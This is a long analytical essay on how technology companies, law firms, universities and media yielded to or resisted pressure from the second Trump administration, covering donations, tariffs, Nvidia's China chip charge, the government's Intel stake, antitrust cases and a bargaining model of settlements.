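Trump's inaugural committee raised a record $239 million, according to Al Arabiya's *Trump inauguration raised record $239 million* (2025). He had raised $107 million in 2017, and Channels Television puts Joe Biden's total at about $61 million. Amazon, Google and Meta each announced gifts of $1 million. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, each gave $1 million of their own money, The Daily Beast reports. The committee had to name its donors but not explain how it spent the money. Amazon and Microsoft later told Congress that they had given more than the committee disclosed, according to NOTUS's *Major Corporations Reported Bigger Donations to Trump's Inauguration Than His Committee Disclosed*.

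Meta gave $1 million, about three minutes' revenue, even though Trump had threatened to jail its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, for life (Fortune, 2024). About 140 people and companies gave at least that much, so the gift can't have bought much advantage over a competitor. Companies may have worried more about being missing from the donor list. Some AI executives later gave much more. In 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump.

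In October 2025 the White House named the donors to Trump's new ballroom. The list, which PBS published, included Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Palantir, but did not show how much each gave. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was not on the list, although Funk (2025), in *The Winklevoss twins and Big Tobacco are on the list of donors*, says its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was involved in the project. Later counts of the donors include Nvidia.

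Fundraisers played a part in some of these companies' decisions to give. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the companies how the gifts had come about. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), Microsoft replied that a fundraiser had contacted it, and Amazon said that starting in August 2025 it had discussed possible amounts and a donors' dinner with the fundraisers.

### Meta's content rules

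Meta made a more important concession on 7 January 2025, when Zuckerberg announced that it would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States. Since 2016, these independent organisations had rated the accuracy of Facebook posts, and Meta had labelled the posts they judged false and shown them to fewer people. Meta replaced this system with "community notes", which users write. A note appears only if users who normally disagree with each other rate it as helpful.

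Meta also relaxed its rules on what users may say about immigration and gender, and moved some of its moderation staff from California to Texas. Zuckerberg said fact-checkers had been too politically biased, a longstanding Republican complaint. When a reporter asked Trump whether Meta was responding to his threats, he answered, "Probably." Three days later, Meta ended its main diversity programmes.

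Trump had no obvious legal way to demand these changes. A platform's choices about what to publish are largely protected speech, so an order to drop the fact-checkers would have been easy to challenge in court. Zuckerberg may also have wanted the changes for his own reasons. He had complained in August 2024 that the Biden administration had pressed Meta to remove posts about Covid-19, and fact-checking was expensive and unpopular with many users. He may have acted both for these reasons and to accommodate Trump, and the public evidence doesn't show which mattered more.

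Zuckerberg also said that Meta would work with Trump against foreign governments that were going after American companies. In February 2025 Trump told officials to consider tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules burdened American firms. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June, two days after he broke off trade talks over it. The European Union resisted longer. It fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million in April 2025, then fined Google €2.95 billion in September, despite Trump's threats of retaliation.

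### Apple, Amazon and tariffs

Apple has most of its iPhones assembled in China and India, which left it badly exposed to tariffs. On 24 February 2025 it promised to spend $500 billion in the United States over four years. It had announced plans worth $350 billion in 2018 and $430 billion in 2021, so it would probably have spent much of this money anyway.

In April Trump imposed "reciprocal" tariffs on most countries and quickly raised the rate on Chinese goods to 125 per cent, on top of an earlier 20 per cent. On 11 April his administration exempted smartphones, computers and chips from the reciprocal tariffs. Six weeks later he threatened a new tariff of at least 25 per cent on iPhones made abroad. Cook went to the White House on 6 August, raised Apple's pledge to $600 billion and gave Trump an engraved glass disc on a gold base. The same day, Trump said he would put a 100 per cent tariff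 on imported chips but exempt companies that were building in the United States, including Apple. He had not imposed the iPhone tariff by the end of the year.

The April exemption was worth a great deal to Apple, but it covered every importer of the same goods, including competitors that had pledged nothing. The administration also had an obvious interest in avoiding a sharp rise in phone prices. The August promise is better evidence of an exchange, because Trump announced it beside Cook and tied it to spending in the United States. Even so, Apple reported tariff costs of about $800 million in the quarter to June 2025 and $1.1 billion in the next.

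In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind the reciprocal tariffs did not authorise any tariffs. Importers that had offered Trump nothing therefore got relief too, ten months after Apple, but Trump replaced some of the tariffs under other laws.

Amazon gave way on the much smaller matter of showing customers how much tariffs added to its prices. After a news report in April 2025 said it planned to do this, the White House called the plan a "hostile and political act", and Trump telephoned Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Within hours Amazon said that one of its teams had considered the idea for a low-cost section of the site, but that the company had never approved it and would not go ahead.

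### Nvidia's 15 per cent

Nvidia designed its H20 chip for Chinese customers, making it weak enough to comply with the Biden administration's export rules. In April 2025 the Trump administration barred its sale to China anyway. Nvidia expected the ban to cost it $5.5 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025).

In July, during a trade truce with China, officials signalled that they would license the H20 after all; the demand for money came later. Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the government's share was an add-on and an opportunity to raise revenue. Trump said in August that he had asked Huang for 20 per cent and that Huang had talked him down to 15. AMD, a smaller chip designer, accepted the same rate for one of its own chips. Nvidia said that it followed the government's rules for taking part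 in world markets (Combs, 2025).

This was an attractive bargain for Nvidia, which had already made many of the chips. A licence would let it keep $85 of every $100 in sales to China instead of receiving nothing.

But the government had barred the H20 on security grounds, and a payment doesn't reduce the security risk. The administration answered that the risk was minimal, according to *Taking 15% Cut of Nvidia's China Sales Creates New Risks*. If so, it had little reason to bar the chip. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, warned against giving the government an incentive to license technology that would strengthen Chinese AI.

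The bargain also looked unlawful. The Export Control Reform Act forbids the government from charging a fee for submitting, processing or considering a licence application. Several former officials cited that rule to Export Compliance Daily (2025), which also reported that the government had not made the payment a written condition of the licences. The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports, although it allows fees that cover the cost of a permit, as TechTarget explains. A percentage of sales has no obvious connection to that cost. Nvidia was the company best placed to challenge the charge, but it had a reason not to because it wanted the licence.

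At first the arrangement produced almost no money. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in late August that the government had expressed an "expectation" of 15 per cent but published no regulation requiring it, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia warned in a filing that such a requirement could lead to lawsuits, and that it might be able to export without paying if the government never made the policy law (Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Raises Concerns Over 15% China Sales Fee Lawsuit*). Meanwhile the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the H20. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025, and 15 per cent of that would have been $7.5 million.

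In December Trump offered a similar deal for the more powerful H200, with a 25 per cent charge. In January 2026 the government formalised the charge as an import tariff, which it could collect because the chips are made in Taiwan and would pass through the United States on their way to China. Using an import tariff may help the government avoid the ban on export taxes. Lawfare still considers the charge an illegal licence fee and says that "revenue-for-access" has become the administration's export control policy for advanced AI chips.

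Nvidia eventually sold licensed chips to China, worth $2.4 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). A 25 per cent charge on all of these sales would have come to $600 million. The sales were only about 2 per cent of Nvidia's $115.8 billion total revenue for the quarter, and the company said it had stopped the shipments although it still had permission. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace" (*Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

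Huang had resigned from Nvidia earlier that month amid reports of an alleged affair with a suspected Chinese intelligence operative. On 22 November Trump publicly called for his return, and the board reinstated him the next day, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026). Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang and urged Nvidia to continue its internal investigation into whether it had complied with export controls.

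According to Mollman's *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*, Trump had also reportedly joined a board meeting by telephone to argue for Huang. Nvidia said it had relied on senior officials' input in concluding that Huang posed no security risk. Few companies have received a more valuable favour from the president, whose administration licenses Nvidia's exports and was still investigating the company. No public evidence shows that Huang's earlier concessions led to this favour, and Trump may simply have thought Nvidia would do better with Huang in charge.

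### The government's stake in Intel

Intel was in a weaker position than Nvidia. It lost about $19 billion in 2024 and was relying on money from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories in the United States. In late 2024 the Commerce Department agreed to give Intel up to about $7.8 billion as it reached construction milestones, and the government had also awarded it up to $3 billion for a secure military chip programme. Intel's finance chief called the main contract "ironclad" that December. Trump then called the CHIPS Act a "horrible, horrible thing", and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signalled that he might withhold grants.

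On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in Chinese companies. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, had just raised similar concerns, and a company that Tan once led had pleaded guilty to illegal sales to a Chinese military university. A president cannot legally dismiss the head of a private company, but Tan went to the White House on 11 August. Trump later said he had proposed during the visit that the country be given 10 per cent of Intel, and that Tan had "walked in wanting to keep his job". *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026), from a lawsuit by an Intel shareholder, includes these remarks.

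Court documents from that lawsuit show that David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, then told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", because Trump expected to announce the deal that Friday. Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse but said that "rejection will have consequences" he could not predict. He also urged Intel to consider how useful the administration's support could be, for instance in its dealings with customers. The board's minutes described the proposed terms as unattractive, but the directors approved a deal two days later (Stan 2026, *'Rejection will have consequences'*, drawing on reporting by WIRED).

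Under the agreement of 22 August, the government released $5.7 billion in remaining CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion for the military programme in exchange for 433.3 million shares, about 10 per cent of Intel. It paid $20.47 a share when the market price was $24.80, an immediate paper gain of $1.9 billion (Fortune, 2025). It can also buy roughly another 5 per cent at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factory business. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters, according to GovCon Wire.

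Whether Intel got anything for its shares depends on what would have happened to the grants. If the money was already Intel's by right, the company gave away shares worth nearly $11 billion. Trump boasted that he had "PAID ZERO" for them. But Intel had not reached all its milestones. Tan had also said in July that he was slowing construction in Ohio, and under the original contract the government could withhold money for projects that Intel failed to finish. The deal released Intel from most of those obligations. If Intel would otherwise have lost the grants, it sold the shares at a discount of about 17 per cent, which is much less alarming. The truth is probably in between, since Intel had already earned some of the unpaid money.

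The shareholder, Richard Paisner, argues that the deal was void because no law allows the government to take shares in return for these grants. Intel acknowledged when it announced the deal that a court or Congress might later find it unauthorised. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration's Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*, a former Pentagon official also argues that the legal basis is weak. Congress has allowed only a few agencies to own shares in companies. The administration has made about 30 such deals, relying on the CHIPS Act and the Defense Production Act, which earlier governments used for grants and loans. The former official still thinks public ownership could help secure supplies of chips and critical minerals if Congress set clear rules. That is a reasonable case for public ownership, but it does not justify threatening a board.

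Paisner also objects that Skadden advised Intel on the deal. The law firm had promised $100 million of free legal work in its own bargain with Trump five months earlier, and Paisner alleges that some of it was for the Commerce Department, the other party to the Intel deal. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate payment of the grants. Intel and the department asked a federal court in Delaware to dismiss the case in May 2026, according to Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026). The judge was due to hear arguments on 10 December.

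Tan kept his job. According to *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026), the government's shares were worth about $61 billion on 22 June 2026 but about $24 billion by early November. Even the lower figure is more than twice what the shares were worth when the government received them, so Intel's other investors gained too. Some of that gain may reflect confidence that the government would not let Intel fail. Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel less than a month after the deal. This fits Shapiro's hint about customers, but Huang said the administration had played no part.

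### The antitrust cases

The largest companies had much more at stake in antitrust cases than in most of these bargains, because the government wanted to break some of them up. Trump's first administration had brought two of the five cases, and Biden's had brought the other three.

| Case | Filed | Main rulings | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, search | October 2020 | Illegal monopoly (August 2024); no forced sale of the Chrome browser (September 2025) | Both sides appealing |
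| Meta, purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp | December 2020 | Meta won (November 2025) | Government appealed in January 2026 |
| Google, advertising technology | January 2023 | Illegal monopoly (April 2025); no forced sale of the ad exchange (September 2026) | Government may appeal |
| Amazon, online retail | September 2023 | No verdict | Trial ahead |
| Apple, smartphones | March 2024 | Judge refused to dismiss the case (June 2025) | Trial ahead |

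Meta is the clearest example of a company that courted Trump and failed. Zuckerberg had donated to Trump's inauguration, changed Meta's content rules and settled Trump's lawsuit, and he lobbied Trump in person to settle the antitrust case. According to the Wall Street Journal, Meta offered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) $450 million and later close to $1 billion, but the agency wanted at least $18 billion. The trial began on 14 April 2025 as planned. Meta won seven months later because Judge James Boasberg found that it faced too much competition from TikTok and YouTube to be a monopoly, a reason unrelated to its relations with Trump.

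The government also kept trying to break up Google. In March 2025 the Justice Department dropped its demand that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, but it still wanted Google to sell Chrome. On 2 September, Judge Amit Mehta refused to order that sale. Two days after this ruling against his own Justice Department, Trump congratulated Google's leaders at a White House dinner. The department has since told an appeals court that Mehta's remedies are too weak, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). It also wants to stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others. The two sides asked the court to hear their appeals as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

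In the advertising case, Judge Leonie Brinkema refused on 2 September 2026 to make Google sell its ad exchange, the marketplace where publishers auction advertising space (Rijo (2026), *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*). She instead ordered changes in how Google runs the business. Federal enforcers have failed in all three attempts to break up a large technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. In each case the government asked for a break-up and a judge refused, so these results alone don't show that friendship with Trump helped the companies.

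Amazon's gifts did not protect it from enforcement either. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had tricked people into joining Prime and made it hard to cancel. The agency called the settlement a historic victory.

Political access may have mattered more in a smaller case. In January 2025 the Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise from buying Juniper Networks, another maker of networking equipment, for $14 billion. The company hired advisers with close ties to Trump's circle, and the department settled on fairly mild terms in June, shortly before trial. In July it dismissed two senior antitrust officials who had reportedly opposed the settlement. One of them, Roger Alford, publicly accused department leaders of favouring well-connected lobbyists. The department said it had decided the case on its merits. Alford had a grievance,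 but unlike most outside critics of the other bargains, he knew from the inside how the department had handled the case.

### Evidence of a return

Public Citizen, an advocacy group critical of Trump, found in November 2025 that 16 of 24 corporate donors to the ballroom held government contracts, worth nearly $43 billion in the previous year and $279 billion over five years. By June 2026 it had counted 27 corporate donors, 16 of which faced federal enforcement actions or had faced actions that the administration suspended, Fortune (2026) reported.

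These figures show that many donors depended on the government and so had a motive to please Trump, but not that the gifts changed any decision. Lockheed Martin, one of the donors, would have won large military contracts without giving to the White House ballroom. The enforcement count also combines companies the government was still pursuing with companies it had stopped pursuing, and these point to opposite conclusions about whether donors got better treatment. A useful test would compare donors with similar companies that gave nothing.

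*The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee, Megginson and colleagues, 2025) made that kind of comparison for Trump's first term, when companies could ask the government to exempt particular Chinese products from tariffs. The study matched about 7,000 applications from listed companies with the companies' political contributions. An application had about a one in five chance of approval if the company had contributed to Republicans, and about one in ten if it had contributed to Democrats.

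Companies that give to Republicans may differ from other companies in ways a study cannot fully measure, so this finding does not prove that the contributions bought approval. It is still much stronger evidence than the timing of a dinner or a donation, because thousands of companies asked officials for the same thing under the same rules. The second administration's largest favours to technology companies have been product-wide exemptions and individual bargains, which leave far fewer cases to compare.

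## Why institutions settle, and what settling and resisting brought them

An institution can expect to win in court and still have good reason to settle. Perkins Coie won its final ruling eight weeks after Trump signed the order against it, and Harvard waited more than four months for its ruling after the administration froze its grants. In that time a law firm can lose its clients, and a university has to find other money to pay its scientists. Even if the institution wins, clients or donors may prefer one with fewer enemies in Washington.

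### Losses before a judgment

Paul Weiss drafted a lawsuit before it made its deal. Brad Karp explained the change in an email to his staff, which Lat (2025) published in *Brad Karp’s Email To Paul Weiss About Its Deal*. He wrote that clients had said they would have to leave even though they wanted to stay, and that he thought the firm was very unlikely to survive a long dispute. Karp was defending a decision he had already made, so he had reason to stress the danger.

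Law firms are unusually fragile, though. Professional rules don't let them raise money from outside shareholders or stop departing lawyers from taking clients. When a partner leaves with a few large clients, the others must pay the same rent and salaries out of less income, which gives the next partner a reason to go. Lawfare cites a law professor's opinion that firms would have faced "death spirals", much like bank runs, if they had not settled. In a bank run, it makes sense to withdraw your money once other people are withdrawing theirs, even if the bank was sound beforehand.

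John Morley, a Yale law professor who has studied how law firms collapse, thinks an order that survived the first request for a temporary injunction would very probably have killed the law firm it targeted. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Attacks Could Have Killed Law Firms, Yale Prof Says*, he does not blame the leaders who settled, but he thinks the four firms that sued made the right choice, though a risky one.

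Other institutions lose money at a different pace. A university's unpaid research bills grow each month, while a company waiting for merger approval may lose little until its deadline and then lose the whole deal.

### A bargaining formula

A simple formula shows how such losses become concessions. It comes from a model of trade coercion between states, which Kranz (2026) sets out in *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security*. One country threatens another with a trade crisis unless it makes a concession, and both would suffer if the crisis went ahead. Kranz assumes that they reach the Nash bargaining solution, a standard result in economics. In this version of it, the two sides share the benefit of avoiding the conflict equally. If D is the defender's loss from continued conflict and C is the coercer's loss, the concession is

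x = (D − C) / 2

Suppose a university would lose 10 by fighting on and the government would lose 2. These numbers are invented, and the units don't matter. An agreement saves the two sides 12 in total, so each should end up 6 better off. That happens when the university concedes 4, because it then loses 4 instead of 10, and the government gains 4 instead of losing 2.

If donors and the public rallied round the university and cut its loss to 6, the concession would fall to (6 − 2) / 2 = 2. Raising the government's loss from 2 to 6 instead would have the same effect, and a run of embarrassing defeats in court might do that. If the two losses were equal, the government could extract nothing, and in Kranz's model it would not make the threat.

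In the formula, a strong legal case helps an institution only by changing one of the losses, for example by winning a quick injunction. Columbia's leaders could therefore believe that they might win in court and still agree to pay $221 million.

The formula fits a government and its own citizens somewhat loosely. It assumes that both sides know what a fight would cost, but Columbia and the White House could only guess. It also assumes that the government would rather avoid the fight, whereas Morley told Bloomberg Law that the aim was "to extract a demonstrative form of obedience". A government that wants to frighten other institutions benefits somewhat from a public fight, which lowers C and raises the concession it can demand. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Rattles Top Law Firms Before Bowing Out of Court Fight* (2026) reports that some firms Trump never targeted have become more careful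 about which clients and cases they take, so the money an institution pays may be a small part of what the government gains.

### Resisting alone

In Kranz's model, a social norm against yielding to coercion reduces the defender's loss, because people put up with more hardship before they turn on their leaders. Large law firms had no such norm in March 2025. Karp wrote that Paul Weiss had tried to persuade other firms to publicly support Covington and Perkins Coie, and then waited for other firms to support it. He wrote that it learned instead that some competitors were approaching its clients and trying to recruit its lawyers. The New York Times' *Why Big Law Firms Aren’t Standing Together Against Trump’s Assault* (2025) suggests that fear of losing partners and clients to competitors may also have motivated the firms that settled next.

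This is a collective action problem. If every large firm had refused to deal, a nervous client would have had no safer firm to move to, and the orders would have done much less damage. But each firm could do better by keeping quiet, or by picking up the clients of a firm that resisted. Each settlement also gave clients another place to go, which made resistance more expensive for the firms that had not settled. Orts, a critic of the firms' disunity, told NOTUS that if the government can cow the strongest players, many weaker ones will give in too.

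John Relman, a civil rights lawyer, tried to rally firms after the Paul Weiss deal and met "surprising equivocation". In Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Firms Who Surrendered to Trump’s Demands Ended up Losing* (2026), he argues that the firms' failure to stick together also gave the White House an opening to attack universities. The dates do not support this for Columbia, because the administration cancelled the university's grants on 7 March, almost two weeks before any law firm settled. The argument is more plausible for universities the administration targeted later.

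Institutions find it much easier to resist together. The universities that refused the White House's compact in October 2025 had all received the same document and could read one another's answers. Institutions usually lack that advantage when the executive branch bargains with each of them separately. A university negotiating privately over its own frozen grants does not know what the others would accept and has to worry that they will settle first.

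Political scientists have described the same problem in other countries. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way use the term "competitive authoritarianism" for governments that hold real elections but use state agencies to weaken their opponents. In a February 2025 essay in Foreign Affairs, they warned that business owners, donors and university leaders in the United States might each make a rational decision to stay out of trouble, and that together these decisions would leave the opposition much weaker. Whether the United States belongs in their category is disputed, and its courts have ruled against the administration in many of these cases. But the warning applies to any government that can punish its critics one at a time.

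Settling also harms people who have no part in the negotiations. A lawyer at the National Immigrant Justice Center told a court that large firms had stopped taking new cases from the center "due to messaging from the White House" (Strom, 2026, *Paul Weiss Deal With Trump Haunts Industry One Year Later*). A firm's partners have no financial reason to consider that harm when they decide what to concede.

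Public support can make up for the lack of allies, but it may not last as long as a lawsuit. *The Price of Political Ties* (Baldwin, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2026) studied donations by corporate political action committees, which raise money for candidates. It found that companies withdrew visible support when public attention to an issue rose and resumed it once attention faded. Companies that sell to consumers reacted more strongly. Customers' protests helped bring Jimmy Kimmel back to ABC within a week, but a dispute over broadcast licences can last for years, and few customers will follow it for that long.

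### The risk of another demand

A settlement is worth much less if the government can make more demands later. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which one side would benefit from making a binding promise but has no way to do so. ABA Journal's *Some want to leave law firms with White House agreements* reports that a Justice Department lawyer said at a May 2025 hearing that he knew of no written agreements with the law firms beyond what the press releases described. Columbia got a formal contract, but it still leaves the government free to punish the university for anything new. Institutions also can't rely on the assurances of the officials they negotiate with. When the Justice Department tried to drop its appeals against the four law firms, it had to reverse itself within a day.

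A later government may also hold the deal against the institution. *Corporate America's Trump bet at risk as Democrats threaten probes* (Hoffman, February 2026) described the political risk for companies that had spent 2025 reorganising themselves to suit the president.

Kranz's model covers a single crisis, but it is easy to add the chance of another. Let p be the probability that, after each settlement, the government returns with a demand of the same size. An institution that concedes 4 each time should expect to give up

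4 + 4p + 4p² + … = 4 / (1 − p)

If the government never returns, settling costs a total of 4. If there is a one in two chance that it returns after each deal, the expected total is 8, and with a three in four chance it is 16. If suing costs the full 10 but ends the matter for good, it is cheaper than settling when p, the chance of return, is above 0.6.

Public support does not necessarily make suing the better choice, because it improves the terms of a settlement more than it reduces the harm from a fight. With the institution's loss down to 6 and each concession down to 2, suing is better only if p exceeds two-thirds.

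This calculation changes if a judge blocks a sanction within days, as happened with the law firms. If that cut the institution's loss from 10 to 3, suing would bring a smaller loss than even one concession of 4, and the formula would put a fair settlement at only 0.5. But a lawsuit may not end the dispute either. Harvard won back its grants and then faced new investigations and another lawsuit. If the government returned after half of its defeats and each new fight brought a loss of 10, resisting would bring an average loss of 20, and settling would bring a smaller one unless p was above 0.8.

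### The four sectors compared

| Sector | Pressure used | Speed of harm | Concession | Later demands | Court result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law firms | Executive orders that threatened clients' contracts | Days | $940 million of free legal work; promises on hiring | Subpoenas for records and testimony | Four firms won; appeal undecided |
| Universities | Frozen or cancelled research grants | Weeks, with losses growing each month | $406 million from four universities; changes to admissions and discipline | The compact; a lawsuit against Penn for staff details | Harvard won; appeal undecided |
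| Media and platforms | Trump's private lawsuits, alongside merger and licence reviews | Months, or the date a merger agreement expires | About $91.5 million; an ombudsman at CBS | Early review of ABC's licences | ABC won a preliminary order; the Wall Street Journal won a dismissal; the New York Times and BBC cases continue |
| Large technology companies | Tariffs, export rules, withheld subsidies | Immediate for tariffs and export bans | Investment pledges, changed content rules, a share of Nvidia's sales, 10 per cent of Intel | A higher charge on Nvidia's next chip | Supreme Court ruled against the emergency tariffs; a shareholder's challenge to the Intel deal continues |

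Institutions in every sector faced further demands after accommodating the administration, but those demands were not always as burdensome as the original ones. Brown and Penn, for instance, turned down the compact without losing their settlements. A model that treats every demand as equally burdensome therefore probably overstates the burden of settling.

Technology companies stand out because they seldom went to court. A judge can order the government to leave a law firm alone, but a company like Nvidia needs the government's permission to sell advanced chips to China, which is harder to get through a lawsuit.

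### Revenue and departures

The best data on what followed come from law firms. For *Trump Deals For Biglaw Are A Data Point*, Lat asked the research company SurePoint to track the number of lawyers in the American offices of 14 firms between 1 March and 8 September 2025. The nine that had settled shrank by 4.9 per cent on average. The four that had sued, together with Covington, which had done neither, shrank by 2.8 per cent. The hundred highest-earning American firms shrank by 1.7 per cent on average.

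Two firms account for much of this apparent penalty for settling. Cadwalader shrank by 11 per cent and A&O Shearman by 10 per cent. A&O Shearman, formed by a merger in 2024, had already announced that it would cut its partners by a tenth. If the averages count every firm equally, the other seven settling firms lost an average of only about 3.3 per cent, close to the figure for the firms that did not settle. Among the firms that sued, Perkins Coie lost 8 per cent of its lawyers while Jenner & Block stayed level. The only two firms in the group that grew, Milbank and Simpson Thacher, had made deals.

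Six months is also a short time in which to measure departures, because a partner may need months to arrange a move and many wait for the large payments that firms make at the end of the year. Strom's figures for Paul Weiss are more useful because they cover a full year. More than 260 lawyers left in the year to mid-March 2026, 70 per cent more than in the previous twelve months. Departures among associates, the firm's junior lawyers, rose from 128 to 224, and hiring fell by about a quarter. Comparing Paul Weiss with its own past avoids comparing unlike firms, but it cannot separate the effect of the deal from that of other changes. Lat notes that the firm was also moving away from litigation towards corporate transactions.

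Revenue is weaker evidence for the critics. In 2025 Kirkland & Ellis, which settled, took in $10.56 billion, nearly 20 per cent more than the year before, according to Above the Law's *The 2026 Am Law 100 Is Out, And Surprise* (2026). Jenner & Block, which sued, reported revenue growth of nearly 15 per cent, to $783.5 million, and its average profit per equity partner rose by about 18 per cent. Large firms grew by an average of 13 per cent, according to Wells Fargo data in Bloomberg Government's *Steptoe Grows Revenue 10% in Busy Year for Trade, Regulation*. LawFuel reports that nearly all of the 13 firms that had received orders or made deals increased their revenue.

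Relman points out that profits per partner rose at all four firms that sued. This is good evidence that a firm can survive a fight with the president, but it doesn't show that fighting was more profitable than settling, because income was rising at almost every firm.

### Different institutions from the start

None of these comparisons can show what would have happened if a settling firm had sued. Van Nest, a litigator quoted in Daily Journal's *A year after Trump’s law firm orders*, said the split between the two groups reflected a widening divide between litigation-focused firms and global ones. Susman Godfrey is a specialist trial firm whose clients hire it to fight. Kirkland earns much of its money from mergers and private equity, where clients want quick approval from regulators. In the formula's terms, Kirkland might have lost a much larger share of its business than Susman Godfrey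 in a long conflict with the government.

The bias can also favour the firms that settled, because several of them were already growing fast. Milbank's profits per equity partner rose by 33 per cent in 2024, before any firm had made a deal, so its later growth is weak evidence that accommodation helped.

Institutions choose to sue partly because they expect to survive it, so their survival is a poor guide to whether the ones that settled would have survived too. Harvard has the largest endowment of any American university, which helped it bear months without federal money. The news companies that refused to pay Trump mostly had no merger or broadcast licence at stake.

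Choosing whether to settle was harder in March 2025 than it looks now. Four judges have since ruled for four law firms, but Karp could not have known that they would. If one order had survived and its target had collapsed, as Morley expected, most people would now consider Paul Weiss prudent. Covington neither sued nor settled, and its headcount hardly changed. But Trump's memorandum against Covington was much narrower than the orders, so Covington's experience is weak evidence of whether Paul Weiss could have waited.

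### Prudence or an invitation

Critics of the deals claim that accommodation does not end the government's demands and that it encourages new ones. The evidence for the first claim is strong. Common Dreams' *Capitulation to Trump Is a Losing Strategy, Again* cites the July 2026 subpoenas to argue that "appeasing a bully will never produce finality", and the nine firms that settled did not get it. But the Justice Department also sent subpoenas to the four firms that had sued and to Covington, so the episode can't show that settling attracted the demand.

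The administration has made some demands of organisations regardless of how they had behaved. In January 2026 the chairman of the FTC warned more than 40 law firms that taking part in a diversity certification programme might be "anti-competitive collusion". Within two weeks, the non-profit behind the programme said it would pause it. Also in January, Trump told defence contractors to stop buying back shares and to cap executives' pay, according to Insurance Journal's *CEOs on Guard as Trump Rattles Companies With Series of Edicts* (2026). At the same time, he was proposing to add $500 billion to the Pentagon's budget.

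The order of events and Trump's own statements are better evidence that concessions encourage demands. Lat predicted in March 2025 that the Paul Weiss deal would encourage more baseless orders, and Trump signed three more within three weeks. Firms that settled later also promised more, and Trump cited ABC's payment when he talked about going after the network again. But resisting did not reduce the administration's demands either, at least for Harvard.

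Strom noted in March 2026 that Trump had not targeted another law firm since the judges ruled against the orders. Court defeats may well have discouraged him, which would mean that the firms that sued protected the rest of the profession. Or he may have stopped because he had already obtained most of what he wanted. The timing fits either explanation. He signed the last order on 9 April 2025, after judges had begun to block the orders temporarily but before any final ruling, and the last five firms settled two days later.

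The case that settling was prudent rests mainly on how little some institutions gave up. Paul Weiss promised $10 million of free legal work a year when, by Karp's account, it already provided more than $130 million. The Oversight Project, a conservative group that accuses large firms of serving liberal causes, sought free legal help from the firms that had made deals. One of its lawyers, Samuel Dewey, complained to Bloomberg Government that the orders had had little effect and called for new ones addressing the whole profession. If the president's allies got so little, the firms may have gained a year of relative calm for a small concession, though Dewey's proposal shows that such a settlement can leave the other side dissatisfied.

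This defence works better for Paul Weiss than for the firms that settled last. Paul Weiss had an order in force against it, clients who said they were leaving, and only one early court ruling to go on. The five firms that settled on 11 April had not received orders, and by then judges had temporarily blocked large parts of the orders against Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block and WilmerHale, all of which were still in business.

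## What AI developers gave the administration and what they kept

During Trump's first year back in office, his administration did not formally punish any American company over its AI policies. Several developers changed their policies anyway, mostly in ways officials liked. Their reasons are harder to establish than those of Paul Weiss or Columbia, which were trying to undo a specific penalty.

A developer may have changed a policy because it feared officials or wanted favours from them, because it expected the change to make money, or because its executives agreed with the administration. Dates help to distinguish these motives, since a change made before the November 2024 election was not a response to the new administration. A company that gives up revenue to keep a policy probably believes in it, and one that openly contradicts officials is unlikely to be acting out of fear.

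### Military work

OpenAI relaxed its rules on military work while Joe Biden was president. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The company then deleted the wider ban but still forbade customers to develop or use weapons, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). A spokesperson said OpenAI wanted clearer rules and hoped to pursue some national security projects, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, objected that the new policy emphasised legal compliance over safety. Palazzolo wrote in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the narrower ban could let OpenAI sell to defence customers.

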